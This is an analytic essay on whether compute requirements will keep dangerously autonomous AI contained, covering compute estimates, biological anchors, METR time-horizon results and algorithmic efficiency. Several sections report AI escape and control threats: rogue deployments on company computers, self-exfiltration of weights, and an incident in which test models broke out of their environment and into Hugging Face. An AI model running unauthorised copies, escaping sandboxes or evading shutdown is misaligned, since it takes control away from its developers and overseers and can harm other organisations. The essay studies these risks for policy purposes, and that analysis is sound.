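# Will the need for computing power keep advanced AI contained?

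## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

According to the containment argument, AI's need for computing power will by itself keep dangerous AI in a few places where people can stop it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable AI models in data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and few places have that many. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the computing work and the chips that do it.

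The containment argument is about dangerous autonomy, meaning an AI's ability to pursue harmful aims over long periods without human help and despite attempts to stop it. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is also dangerous, but the argument does not cover it, because a human supplies the aim and does much of the work.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The steps below are a reconstruction of the argument, and their wording is chosen to give the conclusion the best chance of following from them.

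1. Dangerous autonomy needs far more training compute than any developer has used so far.
2. That amount will stay out of reach.
3. A model of that kind could run only in a few large data centres.
4. The owners of those data centres, or governments, would notice it there and could switch it off.

Therefore dangerous AI stays contained, and regulation can wait.

"Out of reach" could mean out of reach for everyone, in which case nobody ever builds the model and it does not matter where it could run or who could switch it off. It could also mean out of reach for all but a handful of rich companies and states. One of them may well build the model, and containment would then depend on the data centres and the off switch. The second, weaker reading seems more useful to a defender of the argument, since it does not require predicting that nobody will ever pay for the training.

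The step from "contained" to "regulation can wait" requires the further assumption that the containment will last without help from the law. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) starts from a similar picture but reaches the opposite policy conclusion. He notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. He sees this as a reason to act soon, because governments can still track the chips and he expects the chips to spread if governments do nothing.

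### Training a model and running it

Suppose a language model has one trillion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training sets these numbers by repeating a simple process. A program gives the model some text, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. In this example, the developer trains the model on 20 trillion tokens. The finished numbers are saved in a file called the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

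The unit for measuring the work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind that research institute's public database of AI models, gives a rule of thumb. One prediction takes about two operations per parameter. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token. For the imaginary model that is 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (The rule assumes that every parameter takes part in every prediction. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those only the active fraction counts.)

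An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at its peak. Large training runs typically get 30–50% of that, according to Epoch AI. At 40%, a single H100 would take about 9,500 years to train the imaginary model, so the developer would need about 35,000 of them to finish in 100 days. That duration is realistic because OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

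Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes far less computation than training. The weights no longer change, so each token takes only two operations per parameter. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about one sixty-billionth of the training computation. The operator mainly needs enough chip memory to hold the weights. At one byte per parameter, they fill a terabyte, which fits in two ordinary servers with eight H100s each. A copy of the model can therefore run on 16 chips, whereas training it takes 35,000 chips for more than three months.

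Barnett's figures for real models show the same gap. He says training takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running takes "a single cluster of only a few GPUs" (the graphics chips that most AI work uses). He also says the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte.

The premise that a dangerous model could run only in a few large data centres often rests on confusing training a model with running it, which is called inference. The confusion is understandable, because AI companies do fill enormous data centres with inference. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and that over time the compute for all their requests can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The company needs the space because it is running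 a great many copies of the model, and a single copy would not need it.

A defender of the premise therefore needs a reason that concerns running a model rather than training it, and there are at least two candidates. One is size. If dangerous autonomy took a thousand times the training compute of the imaginary model, and the developer split the increase evenly between parameters and data, the model would have about 32 times as many parameters. Running a copy would then take around 500 H100s, which is a large installation but still tiny compared with the cluster that trained it. The other candidate is inference scaling, which means getting better results from a model by letting it compute longer on each task. A model might be dangerous only when it can use a great deal of compute this way. Barnett allows for this possibility, and adds that the sharp line between training and inference reflects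 how AI is currently built and might blur.

### The largest training runs so far

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about four times as much as the imaginary model's training would use.

The word "known" is an important qualifier, because the Grok 4 training figure may be out of date. The summary that gives it also lists the largest data centre as equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists one more than twice that size. Companies also publish less than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models, the most capable ones whose weights stay private, is limited after early 2025. The estimates that do exist can be rough, and Epoch AI grades its entries as accurate to within a factor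 of 3, 10 or 30.

There are only guesses for Anthropic's largest models. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated, based on the company's total chip supply, that Claude Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes his guess and notes that it would be roughly on the long-run trend.

Firmer information came out in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took much less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The very largest models may be exceptions.

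Comparisons between such numbers are a little unreliable because there is no agreed standard for what to count. Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, the later stage, it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, as Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Many estimates cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. McCandlish's figure also includes the later stages, which makes it more striking.

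The trend in training compute is clearer than any single figure. According to *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. This growth is a reason to specify how much compute the containment argument assumes advanced AI will need. If "far more than any run so far" means ten times more, developers will reach it in under a year and a half if the trend continues. A thousand times more would take a little over four years, and a million times more would take between eight and nine.

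Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that if the trend holds, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026 the institute was more doubtful that the trend would continue after that. The leading companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Once that share stops growing, keeping up the pace would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI hardware every year, which Epoch AI thinks feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. A defender of the second premise can cite this limit. But an amount of compute that is out of reach one year can become routine soon afterwards. By Lee's calculation, one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month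 by December 2025.

### Why large compute looked necessary

The belief that powerful AI takes enormous compute comes from the history of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. For decades they performed worse than rival methods, and their supporters thought the problem was a lack of the right algorithms. But "it turned out it was mainly a question of scale", in the words of Geoffrey Hinton, one of their most prominent supporters. *AI's Scale* (2026), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, places the turning point in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest with a network that ran on two graphics chips in a bedroom. Its error rate was 40% lower than that of the best conventional rival.

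In January 2020 a team at OpenAI reported results from training language models of many sizes. Prediction error, which researchers call loss, fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute increased, and the trend showed no sign of breaking at the largest sizes they tried. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later summed them up by writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it.

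The containment argument rests largely on the assumption that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each equal step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before. If dangerous autonomy lies three such steps above today's models, it needs a thousand times the resources, and if it lies six steps above, it needs a million times. MacKenzie sees this curve as a warning of diminishing returns on a very expensive investment, but someone worried about dangerous AI can find it reassuring.

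There is also evidence that some abilities appear fairly suddenly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its small models could barely do arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports the main objection to this evidence, that such jumps may come from tests that give no credit for a near miss, but also notes that a near miss is often worthless in practice, as when a self-driving car almost avoids a crash. If abilities do arrive at thresholds, dangerous autonomy might have one too, perhaps a very high one. But the same suddenness makes it hard to tell from smaller models where the threshold lies, which is a problem for the containment argument.

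The scaling results establish that more compute, used well, produces better models. The first premise requires a different claim, that less compute cannot produce a dangerous model. A scaling law describes one family of methods at one time, and the compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. The law also describes loss in pretraining. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but loss does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning.

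### Not yet, not elsewhere, not for long

People can easily confuse three claims in this debate: that nobody can make a dangerous model yet, that such a model could not leave the data centre where it runs, and that people can always switch it off. The claims are independent. Even if nobody can make a dangerous model in 2026, one made in 2029 might be able to leave its data centre. A model that cannot leave could still do harm through whatever internet access its developer gives it, and stopping it would depend on somebody noticing and being willing to act. People might still be able to stop a model that has copied its weights to outside computers (researchers call this self-exfiltration) if they can find all the copies.

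Barnett says something close to each claim, with qualifications, but rejects the reassuring conclusion. He would let companies keep running today's models under an international agreement, "since these systems are not catastrophically dangerous". He counts as dangerous not only dangerously autonomous models but also those that could help substantially in building a dangerous successor. On whether a model could escape, he says only that if it needs a lot of inference compute to be dangerous, this "may only be feasible on large clusters" that governments already monitor. He also writes that if states cannot trust the monitoring of AI chips, they "might simply power off or physically disconnect" them, which assumes that the states know where the chips are and will give up the economic benefits of using them. Barnett thinks that once a dangerous model exists, no state may be able to prove to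 the others that it has deleted every copy.

The claim that nobody can make a dangerous model yet is closely related to the claim that nobody could make one unobserved. Some proposals for international agreements depend on the second claim. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong that began the day after Anthropic's disclosure, describes one called Plan A. According to the thread, Plan A would make advances in training methods public, on the reasoning that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. backslashN wrote that if frontier models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored compute may already be dangerous or may soon become so. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, answered that it "depends on the compute necessary for the more dangerous capabilities to show up".

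## How much training compute dangerous autonomy needs

Nobody has measured how much training compute dangerous autonomy takes, because nobody has yet trained a model that clearly has it. The first premise of the containment argument is that it takes far more than any developer has used so far. The support for this premise therefore has to come from estimates and from what current models can do. Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, researchers at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the best-known estimates in 2020 to judge when AI might match people at most kinds of work. Both started from the human brain, the only system known to do everything people do.

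### The brain's computation

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the number.

The method Carlsmith trusted most counts the brain's signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, cells that signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that the spikes cross. Carlsmith thinks a neuron spikes once every one to ten seconds, so across the whole brain, spikes cross synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second. A simple model of what one spike does to the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks learning and the brain's other kinds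 of signalling probably fit in the same range, partly because many of these processes are slow.

Carlsmith gave the other methods less weight. One starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can roughly do and scales up to the whole brain. Using image-recognition programs as a stand-in for a slice of the visual cortex, he estimated 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Using programs that imitate the retina, he estimated 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Another method derives an upper limit from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Running on the brain's 20 watts, even an ideal computer of the ordinary kind could not do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The last method, which he only sketched, compares how much information brains and computers move around.

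Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. The range is wide because neuroscientists cannot reliably measure what a neuron does with its inputs in a living, active brain, so nobody knows how much detail a computer model can leave out. The estimate is also of how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. A builder would learn how many bricks are enough, but not how few a better design would need.

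Carlsmith's best guess is that matching the human brain takes roughly the peak computing speed of a single H100. If he is right, one widely sold chip is already fast enough, though it may lack the memory. He stresses that his estimate is little help in predicting when a system that matches the brain will exist, because somebody first has to create and train it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) built on Carlsmith's work to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. By her account, TAI might raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She had no direct way to find the amount of compute, so she made six guesses, each based on a quantity from biology, and gave each a probability.

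The guess based on a human lifetime is the simplest. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 10²⁴ FLOP in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, mainly because AI models of the time needed far more data than a person does to learn something. She raised it again, to 10²⁸, because companies could already afford runs near the low end of her range and none had produced a transformative model. For her highest estimate, she multiplied the time since the first neurons evolved, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation in all animal brains at any one moment, about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The result is 10⁴¹ FLOP, much of it from tiny worms.

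Three more guesses assume a neural network like those of 2020 but scaled up to ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra's formula for these is

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. KP^α is the number of lessons it needs, which grows a little more slowly than P. H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience per lesson. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to carry out a business plan may get none for months. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible, so she split the range into short, medium and long horizons.

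The sixth guess keeps the long lessons but replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10⁸. The reasoning is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible brains.

| Basis of the guess | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's probability | Multiple of Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 20 |
| Neural network, short horizon (typically half a minute) | 10³¹ | 20% | 20,000 |
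| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 6 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon (typically 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60 million |
| Neural network, long horizon (typically a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% | 200 billion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 200 trillion |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude. Much of that range comes from H, which increases about a thousandfold at each step from half a minute to nine hours to a year, and the total compute rises roughly in proportion.

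These guesses strongly support the first premise. Every guess except the least likely one has a median at least 20,000 times the compute used in Grok 4's training run, the largest known. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers would need about six years to reach the short-horizon figure and about eleven to reach the medium-horizon one.

But the figures hold only for the methods of 2020, which have improved a great deal since. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, credits Cotra with getting most of her assumptions right. But it considers her forecast, which centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible, mainly because methods improved much faster than she expected. The multiples in the table therefore overstate how much more compute is needed.

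Transformative AI also requires different skills from dangerous autonomy. A model that multiplies economic growth by ten has to be good at a very wide range of work. A model that pursues a harmful aim and avoids being switched off needs a narrower set of skills, but it has to use them against opponents, which few jobs require. Training it could take less compute than Cotra estimates, or more if the opponents are strong enough.

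The lifetime guess gives a reason to doubt the premise. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up, one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training run, and some people manage to pursue harmful aims for years despite the police. Cotra points out that the comparison is unfair in one respect, because babies may be born with useful expectations about the world that evolution supplied. Still, the comparison suggests that no law of physics puts the requirement above what developers already use. If the requirement is higher, it is because their methods are worse than the brain's.

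### Whether physical limits will stop AI first

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues from physics that AI will run out of better hardware before it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do everything people can (*Why AGI Will Not Happen*, December 2025).

Dettmers's argument begins with the movement of data inside a chip. A chip has to bring numbers from memory to the circuits that process them, and the resources this takes rise with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient but help much less with the movement, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily build a chip with far more raw arithmetic, but it would sit idle for lack of data. By his account, the performance of graphics chips for their price peaked around 2018, and most later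 gains came from one-time improvements, such as faster memory or storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4.

He combines this with a general rule that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. For years better chips provided that growth, so AI companies got steady improvement for steadily rising costs. Without better chips, costs grow exponentially, and he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He also doesn't expect a very intelligent AI to get around these limits, since it would face the same diminishing returns when it tried to improve chips or itself.

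Dan Fu, who leads low-level chip software work at Together AI, answered a week later. According to Together AI's summary of his essay in *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also argued that existing models reflect past hardware, since developers had trained the models of 2025 on older chips and the results from clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips were not yet known.

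The point about wasted arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because even perfect use of the chips would multiply effective compute by at most five, which is one year's growth at the recent pace. Fu's point about lag seems stronger, and evidence from the following year partly supports it. Dettmers had suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, but the measurements described below show no plateau. The two years he allowed for further scaling are not over, however.

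The exchange between Dettmers and Fu matters less to the containment argument than its subject suggests. Even if Dettmers is right and training compute stops growing in 2027, that would prevent dangerous autonomy only if the ability needs more compute than developers will have by then, which is the point in dispute. His case against AGI rests partly on physical work, since data for training robots is expensive to collect, but a model can do harm over the internet without doing physical work. He also thinks small companies can match the performance of the largest ones without comparable resources, which would make compute a less reliable way to keep AI in a few places. And he does not dismiss today's models. When he and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he advised listeners to use AI agents or be left behind.

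### How long a task models can complete

Instead of estimating from biology, the nonprofit METR tests existing models by measuring how long a task they can complete. It first has human experts do a set of mostly software tasks, with extra pay for speed or success. A task's length is the average time taken by the experts who succeed, according to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve relating task length to the chance of success, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

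GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and OpenAI's o3 nearly two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. METR published its latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. People who follow the subject closely did not expect this. A forecast described in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (a post on the Effective Altruism Forum) had put the figure for the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

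These gains did not require anywhere near as much training compute as most of Cotra's figures. By McCandlish's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. The results also bear on Cotra's uncertainty about H. Developers train language models largely on the very short task of predicting the next token, yet the models can do week-long tasks. Cotra had described the possibility that skills learned over short periods, with little compute, would carry over to long ones. For software, at least, this now looks closer to the truth than the view that a model must practise each long task from start to finish, which favours the lower figures in the table.

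Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, argues that the short-horizon guess must be wrong because models have already mastered tasks lasting seconds without becoming AGI. The post seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is the length of a lesson during training, with METR's, which is the length of a task the finished model can do. A model trained on short lessons can still do long tasks.

The newest METR figures are rough because the test set has few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long a person would need for them. Doublings in task length also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to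 5 hours.

The kind of task is a bigger problem for anyone reading the figures as a measure of autonomy. Software can usually be tested quickly to see whether it works, and developers can train models against such tests. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did badly on them. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

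A 50% success rate is also a low standard for an AI that is trying not to get caught. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate and completes a 40-hour task half the time. It would complete four such tasks in a row only about 6% of the time, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly spread, but the example shows that a model with a long time horizon may still be unable to operate for months against opposition.

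### Rogue deployments and the Hugging Face break-in

In a report published in May 2026, METR studied something closer to dangerous autonomy. With the cooperation of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, it examined whether the models those companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", which means running copies of a model on the company's computers, without permission, for the model's own ends. It concluded that the models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. The motive could simply be to finish a task. In a video about the report, the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) explains that training rewards models for finishing tasks by almost any means, and that extra computing power often helps.

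Keeping such a deployment going was harder. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. He estimated that the company would catch a real one within days, or at most weeks, because serious damage takes many steps and each could be noticed. The models tested were also poor at telling good plans from bad ones and made mistakes a competent person would have avoided. They were no better at supporting themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four attempts.

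Two months later, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of a closed-off environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes the break-in and the bill on emergency shutdowns that two members of Congress introduced the same week.

The incident is strong evidence that at least one developer had already used enough compute to produce a model that can escape a test and break into another company, since OpenAI had already trained the models involved. It is much weaker evidence about whether such models could stay hidden for months. Models are good at problems that give quick feedback, such as a break-in, where an attempt either works or fails. A model trying to stay hidden gets almost no feedback until it is too late to correct a mistake.

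### Serious incidents and determined states

The most direct support for the first premise comes from METR itself. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well.

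That is a considered judgement from people who had tested the models, and it fits what they found in May, but they were not confident in it. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Any safety that comes from limited capabilities will also end once the models improve enough. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, from one work week to about ten. The models' judgement may improve more slowly, but METR has far less data on how fast it is improving.

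Whether the first premise is true depends on how capable an AI must be to count as dangerous. If causing a serious incident is enough, the Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample to the premise. A defender can fairly reply that a single break-in is not dangerous autonomy, which has to last despite attempts to stop it. This reply defends the premise but weakens the conclusion that regulation can wait, because laws also have to deal with incidents that are over in a few days.

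Resisting a determined state would be much harder for an AI. A government can seize computers, cut power and network connections, and keep searching for copies for months. No existing model has shown that it could survive this, and in May METR did not expect the models to stay hidden for long from a single company. Nobody has refuted the premise for this case, and such an AI may well need much more training compute than any developer has used so far.

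Nobody has shown, however, that dangerous autonomy needs larger training runs than today's, and the evidence from 2026 gives some reason for doubt. The models mainly lacked judgement in planning, noticing their own mistakes and anticipating what other people would do. Wiblin says nobody yet knows whether scaling up current training will fix this or whether new data and methods are needed. If scaling is enough, the compute required could be very large, and Cotra's higher figures might be roughly right. If a better method is needed instead, the first AI that can hold out against a state could come from a training run no larger than those developers already do.

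## How fast better algorithms lower that amount

The compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, because researchers keep finding better ways to train models. This counts against the second premise of the containment argument, that the compute for a dangerous model will stay out of reach. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Despite its name, it also covers improvements in training data.

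If a new method lets a developer match an existing model with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. The developer can then use less compute, or train a better model with the same amount. Researchers multiply actual compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today is equivalent to one of 10²⁶ FLOP using 2020 methods.

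### Estimates of the rate

Most discussions start from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text, and began with a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. The law doesn't account for when a model was built, so the researchers treated N and D as if each counted for more every year. A model from 2022 then behaves like a larger model from 2015 trained on more data. Fitting the law to the 231 models shows how fast the effective values of N and D grow. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, this growth can be converted directly into compute saved.

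"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to train a model to a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year, which people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to a yearly factor of about six to about two.

Over nine years this adds up to a gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure they told readers to treat with caution. No gain in their data was even half that size. They also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, called this assumption clearly false and conceded that the true rate could be much slower.

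Direct comparisons between old and new models give similar rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a standard test of knowledge. Ho converts that difference to a gain of two- to fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year" (quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*).

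Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated a much higher rate in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). He used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. He chose a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The median fall in the compute needed was 16-fold a year across the scores. The weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

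The estimated yearly reduction in compute ranges from twofold to 30,000-fold, depending on the score. The 30,000-fold estimate comes from a line that starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but training methods had not improved that much in a week. Leaving out that one score lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

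Ho reviewed these and several other estimates in February 2026. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, while Scher's benchmark scores also reflect later training, which has improved a great deal. According to Ho, early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as if they had been trained with about ten times as much compute. Part of that saving only shifts compute from training to answering, since reasoning models use more of it for each answer.

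Benchmarks also make newer models look better than they are, because developers tune their models to do well on popular tests and test questions leak into training data. Measured progress depends on which score models have to reach, too. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper on image recognition, explains that early models may need almost unlimited compute to reach a high score. A high target therefore makes new methods look much better than a low one does.

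The difference between catching up and leading matters most for the containment argument. Scher measured how fast developers can match an ability that some model already has. Developers who are catching up know the ability is possible, can often read how the leader achieved it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. A developer trying to reach a new ability has none of these advantages, so efficiency at the frontier may improve more slowly.

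One critic in the comments under Scher's post raised several of these objections but still thought threefold a year was too low for catching up. The critic forecast that the compute needed to reach one benchmark score would fall about 13-fold over the following year. Around tenfold a year therefore seems a reasonable guess for catching up, and 60-fold is probably too high. For the frontier, a figure nearer threefold has better support, though the evidence comes mostly from pretraining.

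### From a rate to a date

If the compute for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time until it falls from C₀ to C₁ is

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a smaller developer can afford 10²⁴. At the chip speeds used earlier, that is the difference between 29,000 H100s running for 100 days and 290 of them. C₀/C₁ is 100, and its logarithm is about 4.6. At threefold a year, ln(g) is about 1.1, so the smaller developer waits 4.2 years.

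| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10× | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.1 |

Although estimates of the rate differ twentyfold, the resulting times range only from one year to four. Even the slowest rate in the table gives a time shorter than governments usually take to negotiate a treaty.

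The formula is less reliable for larger reductions in compute. A single H100 running for a year does about 10²² FLOP. By the formula, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only that much in about eight years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or four years if it fell tenfold. Barnett warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But Ho and colleagues said that their work gives no compelling evidence that extremely small models can ever match much larger ones. Developers have already achieved a hundredfold reduction, but a 10,000-fold reduction at a fixed level of capability is mostly extrapolation.

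### Whether small developers get the same gains

The main challenge to these estimates comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), in which a group at MIT tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improvements with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of neural network that most language models used before 2017. With generous allowances for improvements they could not test, such as better data, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

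Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to inventions that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced the LSTM after 2017. When they trained both types at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, they estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold reduction from all improvements.

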